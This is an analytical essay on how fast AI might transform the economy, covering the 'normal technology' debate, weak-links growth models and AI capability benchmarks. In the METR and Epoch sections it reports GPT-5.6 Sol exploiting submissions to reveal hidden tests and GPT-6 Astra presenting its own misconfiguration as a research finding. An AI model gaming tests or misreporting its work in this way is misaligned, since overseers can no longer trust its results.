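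A breakdown of the working day cannot show which tasks AI will be unable to do. Some meetings exist only because many programmers have to coordinate, and would disappear if there were fewer programmers. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem, and in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, they ask what developers do in those meetings and why AI could not do it. They then turned to engineers' accounts of their work and found three bottlenecks: deciding and specifying what to build, verifying the result and being accountable for it, and the deep understanding that both require.

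Of these bottlenecks, deciding looks the least resistant to automation. A customer's wishes have to come from the customer, but much of the work is drawing those wishes out, noticing where they conflict and writing them up as a specification. Willison, a software developer, finds that AI already helps him decide and verify, though he thinks the value of his work still depends on how deeply he understands the problem. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan himself seems to describe a future where chief executives defer to AI on most of a company's big decisions. If executives could do that, product managers presumably could too.

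Verification is currently under strain. Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, noted that one software project, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 proposed changes open. People used to write code more slowly than they could review it, and AI has reversed that. But the queue shows only that reviewing has not yet sped up as much as writing. Wladawsky-Berger says people must check the work because today's AI is too unreliable for firms to release critical software without understanding it. That reason would weaken as models became more reliable, although he also says that the outer layers' resistance does not come from a lack of capability.

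Better coding ability won't make AI accountable for its work. A court cannot fine a model or send it to prison, and a customer who loses data wants a person or company to answer for it. But a company already answers for the work of thousands of employees without its directors checking each piece, and it can insure against their mistakes. If AI became reliable enough, one engineer might answer for work that now takes fifty. The need for accountability is a good reason to expect that some people will remain, but it doesn't help much in estimating how many.

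An AI system can read a whole codebase faster than any new employee, but it lacks knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as why a team abandoned an earlier design or which customer will object to a change. It could learn some of this if firms let it sit in on meetings and keep a record of decisions. How soon that happens depends partly on the firms, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to work increasingly at specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control, much as industrialisation redefined work almost completely. This work could employ a great many people if demand for software and other services grows enough.

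### The AI Futures Project's replies

The AI Futures Project answered the original essay in 2025. It first objected that people have adopted AI much faster than the theory suggests. In one study, use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In surveys, 62% of programmers used AI to help them code, and 51% of government employees used it daily or several times a week. The project sees the statistical tools for predicting crime or sepsis as outdated products of the 2010s, when there was little else to adopt.

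Fear of errors has not stopped everyone from deploying or using AI, either. In 2025 an untested update led Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to call itself "MechaHitler". X briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already questioned such figures, because someone who tries a chatbot twice a month counts as a user. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance. People spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could draw up a tariff policy with a chatbot in one sitting. This is a fair point about influence, but productivity and employment depend much more on how many hours of work AI changes, so the share of working hours is a better measure for them. That share can also rise quickly. At Anthropic, as the first section noted, agents were working six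 hours for every employee hour by August 2026.

The second objection is that workers use AI without waiting for their employers to adopt it. Some doctors consult ChatGPT without their hospitals' approval, and lawyers have used chatbots so freely that some cited cases that did not exist.

Personal computers are a useful precedent because they also spread desk by desk, in the 1980s. David argues that this helped limit their benefits, since people produced better-looking letters and reports but groups worked together much as before. The BBC describes later research by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt in which many companies got little or nothing from their computers, while those willing to reorganise did well. Individual workers can therefore adopt a technology very fast without producing most of the productivity gain, which comes only when management reorganises the work. AI may do better, since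 an agent can take over a whole task and leave its user less to reorganise.

In the third and most fundamental objection, the AI Futures Project expects the research feedback loop to make AI capable enough to remove the limits itself, including the slow pace of learning from real use. A more efficient learner might learn about society from the several hundred million conversations ChatGPT already has each day. The forecast could hold even if most of the economy lagged behind, because it depends mainly on AI companies, the government and the military. The US Defense Department had recently signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies.

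### Narayanan and Kapoor's answer

Narayanan and Kapoor replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in September 2025, but declined to respond point by point because they felt the two sides were talking past each other. Unlike the AI Futures Project, they do not treat self-improving AI as the central question. They hold that the limits on building and using powerful AI lie mostly outside the systems, so a system could not overcome them by improving its own design. They also doubt that far more intelligence would help as much as their opponents expect. In forecasting elections, for example, they think much of the remaining error is unavoidable and trained teams with simple tools are already close to the limit.

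The claim that better AI cannot remove these outside limits is convincing for slow experiments, weaker for law and weakest for the organisation of office work. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however clever its designers are. Liability rules depend on legislators and courts, who might relax them under pressure from competitors abroad or tighten them after an accident. Reorganising a firm consists largely of planning, writing and persuading, and a sufficiently capable AI could do much of that. New firms could avoid having to reorganise by building their work around AI from the start.

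Both sides have taken part in moderated discussions and, by September 2025, were working on a joint statement of what they agree on. Narayanan and Kapoor still think a middle position is hard to hold, because the two views rest on different ideas of what causes social change. They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. A 2026 critique, *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. A gradual start does not by itself establish that similarity, since an accelerating process can also start slowly.

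When members of the AI Futures Project asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor said it would look pretty much like 2025. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI is better than people at research by September 2027. An uneventful 2027 would count against the scenario's dates, but the AI Futures Project's wider range for when self-improvement starts extends to about 2035.

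## The economists' case that the hardest tasks set the pace

Some economists see another reason besides slow adoption to expect gradual change. They argue that output would rise only modestly even if every firm adopted AI tomorrow and AI did most tasks far better than people. Most goods and services also require tasks that AI cannot yet do, and having plenty of everything else does not make up for a shortage of those.

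### Amdahl's law

A simple version of the argument comes from computing. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can run on many processors at once. The rest of the program limits the total gain. If a share p of the working time becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster.

Suppose coding takes 30% of the time a software project needs. Making the coding ten times faster makes the whole project 1.37 times as fast. Making it instantaneous makes the project only about 1.43 times as fast (1/0.7), so speeding up coding more than tenfold adds little.

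The law assumes the rest of the project stays the same, which is often wrong. A team that can write code very quickly might replace some slower work with extra coding, such as by building three prototypes instead of holding a month of meetings about one design. Faster coding could also lengthen review if it gives reviewers more code to read.

### When cheap work can replace scarce work

Economists allow for this with the elasticity of substitution, applied here to tasks instead of researchers and chips. For two groups of tasks with equal weight, a standard formula for output is

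Y = (½X₁^r + ½X₂^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

where X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of work done in each group and σ is the elasticity. When σ is 0.5, r is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

If both groups start at 1, output is also 1. If AI then raises X₁ to 10, output rises to 1.82. If X₁ becomes infinite, 1/X₁ falls to zero and output is 2, so unlimited productivity in half of all tasks only doubles output. The table gives output for other elasticities, with X₂ still at 1.

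| Elasticity | X₁ doubles | X₁ rises tenfold | X₁ rises 100-fold | X₁ is unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 1.46 | 4.33 | 30.3 | No ceiling |

The ceiling disappears if the elasticity is 1 or more, or if no human task remains. If AI multiplies the work in both groups by ten, output rises tenfold whatever the elasticity, and growth then depends on how fast the economy can build machines, as in the explosive-growth models.

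The elasticity matters little while AI only doubles productivity, but a great deal once AI is a hundred times better. Today's modest productivity gains are therefore weak evidence about which row of the table describes the economy.

The example also assumes that people stay idle once AI takes over their tasks. If half the workforce started in each group, and everyone in the first moved to the second and was as productive as the workers already there, X₂ would double and output would reach 4 instead of 2. Few displaced programmers could become nurses or electricians that easily, but some would find useful work, so ceilings calculated without counting that work are probably too low.

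Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of 0.3. They take it from studies of how easily machines replace workers, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that the figure for tasks should be no higher. They also note that the share of US business income paid for the use of computers fell from around 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%, even though chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

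In Anthropic's scenarios for 2030, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) set the elasticity higher, at 0.5. They note that estimates range from below 1 to above 1. The evidence favours a figure below 1, but all of it comes from machines that were much less versatile than AI may become.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti call essential tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. The usual example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. The launch would have failed no matter how good the rest of the shuttle was.

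They ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at all the tasks in one part of the economy. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, and the amount of other work stays the same, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, infinite software would make the country about 2% richer, and with 0.3 the gain would be under 1%. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by half at an elasticity of 0.5 and by just under a fifth at 0.3. Jones repeated the exercise with half of the economy's inputs in a journal article in the summer of 2026 and found a gain of 19%, according to *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a post on the Conversable Economist blog by the journal's managing editor.

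These ceilings are low, but they do not show how soon the economy could reach them. If AI raised output by 19% over five years, on top of normal growth of 2% a year, the economy would grow by about 5.6% a year. If it raised output by half in the same five years, growth would exceed 10% a year. Either would be a clear break from the trend. The weak-links argument rules out explosive growth as long as people still do essential tasks, but a sudden transformation is still possible if machines take over tasks quickly.

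Jones and Tonetti therefore tried to measure how quickly machines have taken over tasks. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in several industries and estimate how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. For American private business, the automated share rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

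Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. But most of the benefit came from giving machines new tasks. If firms had stopped doing this in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did.

The authors describe their use of ChatGPT to measure automation as "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' minimum advantage falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1.

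### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop to their model. Automation raises output, which pays for more research, and the research improves machines until they can take over more tasks. The economists run the model with two rates of machine improvement.

In the slower simulation, machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business since 1950. Growth rises slowly from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. In the faster simulation, every industry's machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In later results from the May 2026 slides *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), growth in the faster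 simulation reaches 13%.

The faster simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are illustrative at best. The slower one looks reassuring for decades, but its long-run result is very sensitive to the strength of the feedback. Jones and Tonetti measure that strength on a scale where growth explodes above 1. They estimate 0.95 for private business, which would raise growth to 19% a year after a very long transition. At 0.90, growth would settle at 9%. The data come from a chatbot's judgements, so they are not reliable enough to tell 0.90 from 0.95, or 0.95 from 1.

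Jones and Tonetti also vary the share of tasks that machines can eventually do. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve at their own tasks. In the slower simulation, growth looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years, so ordinary growth over the coming decade would be very little evidence about whether growth will later explode.

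### Acemoglu's estimate and what replaced it

For a while, the most cited low forecast was the one that Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published in 2024 in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He reasoned that the total saving from AI equals the share of the economy's work it affects, multiplied by the average saving on that work. His inputs were roughly these:

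- AI could affect tasks that make up 20% of the economy's work.
- Firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks within ten years.
- AI would save 27% of the labour cost of each one.
- Labour accounts for a little over half of total costs.

Multiplying these together gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over a decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then reduced the total to about 0.55%, because the 27% came from experiments on fairly easy tasks.

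Newer technology has made the first three inputs outdated. The 20% came from ratings of what language models could do in 2023, before coding agents could do long tasks on their own. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, and the cost of replacing people who inspect images is a poor guide to the cost of replacing people who write. The 27% was an average from two experiments in which workers used early AI assistants for writing and customer support, and an agent that does a whole task alone can save much more.

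Because Acemoglu multiplied his inputs, errors in them compound. Doubling each of the first three inputs would raise the ten-year gain eightfold, to nearly 6%. His basic reasoning has held up better than his numbers, since a large saving on a small part of the economy is a small saving overall. But the method suits small changes, and it leaves out new products and faster research.

Later in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year. Korinek and colleagues place their modest scenario, with GDP 1.6% higher by 2030, only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. Their substantial scenario is close to forecasts that banks and consultants made in 2023. They don't assign probabilities to their scenarios.

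The extreme scenario tests the weak-links argument. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so scarce tasks hold output back, and it assumes no rapid progress in robotics. Growth still reaches 15% a year by 2030, when AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. Most of the acceleration comes from AI spreading quickly through office work. Faster research contributes very little, because research also depends on physical tasks.

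Assumptions about investment can matter as much as assumptions about AI. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models the European Union, assuming a saving of 20% on each automated task, a figure taken from Acemoglu's discussion. Machines take over an additional 5% of tasks in private industry and 2.5% in public services. The direct saving is about 1% of output. Output rises by 12% because investors supply as much extra capital as firms want at an unchanged price. If the capital stock is fixed instead, the effects are smaller and wages fall rather than rise.

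### How gradual change can turn abrupt

Even steady automation can make output grow unevenly. If the elasticity is again 0.5 and machines have unlimited productivity in every task they can do, output is twice its original level when people still do tasks that account for half of the economy, ten times when their share falls to a tenth, and 100 times when it falls to a hundredth. Automating the first half of the economy therefore adds far less than automating the last few per cent. In practice, shortages of energy and equipment would limit output long before that point.

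Jones argues that automating three-quarters of the tasks in a job can raise wages, because the remaining human tasks become the scarce ones. But wages fall once AI does every task, and he gives Uber drivers as an example.

Employment could change suddenly for a different reason. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) models an economy in which people and AI agents form firms together or separately. Agents differ in how well they do particular tasks (competence) and how well they work with others (coordination). More competent agents raise a firm's output at any size. Better coordination lets a firm grow larger before meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims outweigh the benefits.

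Proposition 5 in their paper sets out when AI would replace people gradually and when suddenly. For every possible mix of people and AI, let a firm choose its best size and record the output per member of its workforce. Then plot this output against the human share of the workforce. AI's capabilities determine the shape of the curve, and there are two cases:

- **Gradual replacement.** If the curve arches upwards (it is strictly concave), mixed firms do better than an average of all-human and all-AI firms. Employers combine the two and reduce the human share smoothly as AI improves.
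- **Sudden replacement.** If the curve sags (it is strictly convex), mixed firms do worse than that average, so people and AI work in separate firms. Everyone keeps their job while human firms produce more for each dollar of cost. Once AI firms produce more per dollar, all the human firms close.

An arch can arise when people and AI have complementary strengths, for example when one is better at coding and the other at writing. A sag can arise when AI is better than people at both the tasks and the coordination, because every extra AI agent then makes the firm more productive and helps it grow. The curve may change from an arch to a sag as AI gets better at coordination, in which case unemployment rises gradually at first and then jumps.

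The proposition holds only under strict conditions. AI must improve without jumps, and the curve must keep the same shape. There must be enough customers and workers for firms to reach their best size, and in the sudden case AI-only firms must already be operating. Markets must be perfectly competitive, and all human workers must be identical. If workers differed, human firms would probably close at different times, and one large jump could become many smaller ones.

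The model also leaves out time. "Sudden" means that a tiny improvement in AI causes a large loss of jobs, even if the firms would take years to close. "Gradual" means only that job losses don't jump as AI improves. In one of the paper's gradual examples, a firm cuts its human specialists from 4.58 to none as AI's skill rating rises from 3 to about 3.3. If AI improved by that tenth in a few months, the specialists could lose their jobs just as quickly.

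The economists present these results as scenarios rather than forecasts. They think AI's effect on employment has been small so far partly because AI agents coordinate poorly, and they cite tests in which teams of agents failed on 41–87% of tasks. It is unclear how well AI will coordinate in future, so the model does not predict when a jump would come.

*From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change without the mathematics. Rebuilding procedures around AI is expensive and risky, so established firms can put it off for years. A new competitor with no old procedures could then show that a rebuilt process works, and the rest of the industry would have to follow quickly.

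### Could the remaining bottlenecks fall quickly?

Jones and Tonetti expect that for at least several decades people will still be needed for some tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks matter for growth. It also predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with the 13% in Jones's faster simulation.

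The reasoning is that older machines each did one job, so every new task needed a new invention, while a system that learns many kinds of work could take over many tasks at once. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this effect.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) adds that inventors can choose what to work on. In Jones and Tonetti's model, each new idea improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. But a task that holds back the whole economy becomes expensive, so companies have a strong reason to direct their research towards it. Coey also suggests treating AI as a stock of digital workers that investors can enlarge, which would directly ease the shortage of human labour.

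In the working paper that shares its title with his slides, Jones replies that growth cannot speed up until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Computers calculate very fast, but people still decide what to calculate. The historical record supports his claim, since US income per person has grown by only about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines and computers, even though companies have always had reasons to fix their most expensive bottlenecks. Past growth already reflects research aimed at bottlenecks, which is a good answer to Coey's first point but a weaker one to the claim that AI differs from earlier machines because it can learn many tasks.

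At the historical rate of automation, machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, so halving the number left takes about 40 years. Automating 90% of them within ten years would require a rate of about 20% a year. Software and computers, the fastest industries in Jones and Tonetti's data, had a rate of a little over 4%.

A rate of 20% is easier to imagine for office work, where one model can serve every firm, than for care or construction. The blogger's forecast depends on general-purpose robots matching a typical human worker by around the end of the decade. Korinek and colleagues end their scenarios in 2030 largely because they do not model rapid advances in robotics.

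The elasticity would still matter after human labour stopped being a weak link, because a shortage of chips or electricity can hold back output just as a shortage of nurses can. The blogger accepts that weak links such as energy would remain, but argues that the elasticity would no longer matter. Growiec and colleagues expect the owners of scarce hardware to receive a rising share of all income in such an economy. But investors can keep adding equipment, so a shortage of it would slow growth without permanently limiting output, although land and some natural resources would still be scarce.

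## Do high test scores mean AI can do whole jobs?

How soon machines take over the work that still needs people depends partly on what AI can do now. Most of the evidence comes from tests, and the results seem to conflict. By late 2026 the leading models could complete software tasks that take an expert about a week, but they could not do ordinary work at Epoch AI, a research organisation, to the standard it expects of its staff.

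### How METR turns test results into hours

METR's time horizons compare AI systems with people who attempted the same tasks. Until November 2026, METR used 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people were skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the AI and worked as fast as they could. METR defined a task's length as the average time taken by those who succeeded.

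An AI agent then tries each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the task's length, measured as the time a human takes to do it. The number α reflects the model's ability, and β reflects how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which p is 0.5 and 0.8.

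An example shows how much depends on the percentage. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and its odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. The curve then gives these chances:

| Length of task for a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 99% |
| 4.4 hours | 90% |
| 10 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 160 hours | 20% |

An employer who could tolerate only one failure in a hundred would trust this model with tasks of up to 24 minutes. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones. Even the 80% horizon depends partly on the curve's shape. Only two numbers determine that shape, so, as METR acknowledges, a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

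A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm could safely hand over the tasks in the first group, but it would first have to find out which ones they were.

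An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do an employee's working day, because the people METR timed were new to each task, which METR compares to being a new hire or freelancer. A fault that takes them eight hours to fix might take an hour for someone who has maintained the program for years. The horizon also measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can keep running. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

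### The November 2026 update

By May 2026 METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) takes these figures from The Information, a technology news site.

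A doubling time of 3.6 months means a tenfold increase every year. If that pace continued, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to 2,000 hours, a full working year, in about 20 months, by the middle of 2028. But METR has mostly estimated how long the tasks in the new set take humans instead of measuring it. Paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be slow and expensive, and more so as the horizon grows.

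The models did worse on tasks that require judgment. In one, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations that its researchers could use. In another, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Press accounts of the first task don't quite agree. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) and Faisal both report that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations good enough to use, and that Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago models were "clearly below the bar". But a summary attached to Faisal's article says that no model cleared the bar. An evaluation can be above the bar and still not good enough to use if the bar marks a competent attempt rather than an evaluation METR would run. On that reading, the models have improved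 a good deal in a year but have not yet produced a usable evaluation.

METR had seen a similar pattern in its June 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried had solved. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

### How solid are the horizons?

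METR's estimate of how fast models are improving is more reliable than its estimate of how capable they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in the estimates of how long people take, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

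Even that error would shift the forecast date at which models reach a given length by only a little over four months, because at the current pace the horizon grows by a factor of 2.3 in that time. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. That would be a more serious problem, because those tasks would look shorter than they are and the doubling time itself could be wrong.

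The choice of tasks also affects the trend. After an earlier revision in January, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The time-horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more.

METR's formula for time horizons assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems. They found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although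 both are tenfold increases.

Some of the progress after GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, was therefore less impressive than it looks on the chart. The correction has little effect on more recent progress, because METR's assumption fits reasonably well above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but that growth may not continue. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports that four reasonable curves fit the earlier data equally well but lead to very different forecasts.

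Measurement has also become harder because models came close to solving every task in the old set, which made small choices in the analysis matter more. Correcting a single mistake cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, according to a March 2026 note from METR. Some models also cheat. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited its submissions to reveal hidden tests, and on another task it extracted code containing the expected answer. Its estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

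These problems concern how well METR measures performance on its own tasks, but most jobs include many other kinds of work. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that chief executives have changed their companies' strategies partly in response to what AI might soon do, although METR's chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace.

### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to paid work. The researchers come mainly from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. They bought samples of past work from freelancers, together with the client's brief and files, and added some projects from other sources. The 240 projects include product design, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few much larger projects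 raised the average to 28.9 hours and $633.

Human evaluators compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that passed. The researchers first tried detailed checklists but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. The evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, so the results don't depend much on individual taste.

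In October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of projects, or about six out of 240. Of the failures, 45.6% involved poor-quality work and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files.

By July 2026 the top rate was 16.1%, or about one project in six. The organisers changed the agents' budget and design between these rounds, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from better models. The distinction may not matter to an employer, who can also spend more on agents. AI judges were a poor substitute for human ones because they rated the work too highly.

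The index is not a representative sample of remote work. It leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, which makes it easier than real freelancing. But it also leaves out back-end software development, because evaluators could not easily judge it on their web platform, and back-end development is probably among the work AI does best. An automation rate of 16.1% therefore does not mean AI could do 16.1% of remote work, and it is hard to say whether the true figure would be higher or lower.

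### Professional tasks with clear instructions

Models do far better on GDPval, a test OpenAI released in September 2025. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and include drafting legal briefs and nursing care plans. Experts in each occupation compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In the first round, they rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of cases. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

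Those results are hard to reconcile with an automation rate of 2.5% in autumn 2025, since both tests used human judges and models of the same generation. Mazeika and colleagues call GDPval the test most similar to theirs, but they say it covers particular kinds of task shared by many professions, such as writing and web search, and does not measure whether AI can complete a project from start to finish. For example, a model can write an excellent report for an architect but still be unable to produce usable drawings.

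### Epoch's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes five kinds of task, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use the right tools, and Epoch judged their work by the requirements it would apply to an employee.

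The two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit for the tested models too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A careful researcher would have suspected the set-up. Errors like this are hard to catch because the report can look finished, and someone has to understand the experiment to notice what is wrong.

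AI failed every task partly because of how Epoch chose them. Its staff removed a task that involved making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If staff remove each task that AI learns to do, AI will always fail the ones that remain. The list of removed tasks would then be a better sign of progress than the average score.

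### What AI companies see in their own work

AI companies have also begun to publish results from real tasks that their staff give to agents. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on real work, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

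Ramez Naam, an author and investor, made a similar comparison at an 80% success rate, using figures from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Faisal reports that Naam's adjusted estimate of the horizon on real tasks is about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, or about five hours for Google and 11 hours for OpenAI.

The size of this gap is uncertain because employees choose which tasks to give an agent, and companies may define success differently from METR. But if agents fail one in five tasks that would take a person only 15 minutes, task length can't be the main problem. Missing background knowledge and unclear instructions are more likely explanations.

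### Why the measures disagree

The tests differ in what they ask for, how they judge it and what they count as success:

| Measure | Work tested | Who judges | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | Self-contained technical tasks | Mostly a program | About a work week at 50% success (November 2026) |
| GDPval | Set tasks from 44 occupations | Experts comparing unlabelled work | As good as or better than a professional in 83% of cases (March 2026) |
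| Epoch | Regular tasks of Epoch's staff | Epoch, by its standards for employees | 65% of requirements met (October 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Whole freelance projects | Trained human evaluators | 16.1% of projects acceptable (July 2026) |

AI agents can score much higher when their work is marked automatically than when people review it. METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks from its study of experienced developers. The agent's code often passed every test, but the same code very rarely passed a manual review. A test can show that a program gives the right output, but a reviewer also cares whether colleagues will be able to understand and maintain it.

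Training adds to this effect. AI companies improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. This works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. The tasks that are easiest to test are therefore also the easiest to train on, so models will tend to do better on them than on work that a program can't check.

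METR's tasks also state clearly what counts as success, which clients and managers often fail to do. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that no model scored above 30% on the messier half of METR's original longer tasks, which most resembled real work. Those models are now old, so the figure doesn't tell us how well current models would do, but it shows that the same model can perform very differently on tidy and messy tasks.

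The size of the projects and the form of the work probably explain why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index gave such different results. Marking and instructions can't explain the difference, because both tests use human judges and written briefs. Freelance clients often want animations, product designs or architectural plans, and models have had much more practice with text and code. A model that can't tell that a chart is cluttered, as happened at Epoch, will also have trouble checking its own drawings.

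Finally, longer work gives a model more chances to fail. If a model has an 80% chance of completing each of a project's five tasks, it completes all five only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), assuming failures are independent and it can't go back and correct them. A person who checks each step can save most of these projects, so a model can be very useful as an assistant long before it can do a job alone.

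### Is the gap closing?

AI is improving at realistic work. OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026, half the October figure. Employees probably hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, in which case the true improvement was larger. The Remote Labor Index and METR's evaluation-design task also show progress, but changes between rounds make the index hard to interpret, and METR's result covers only one task.

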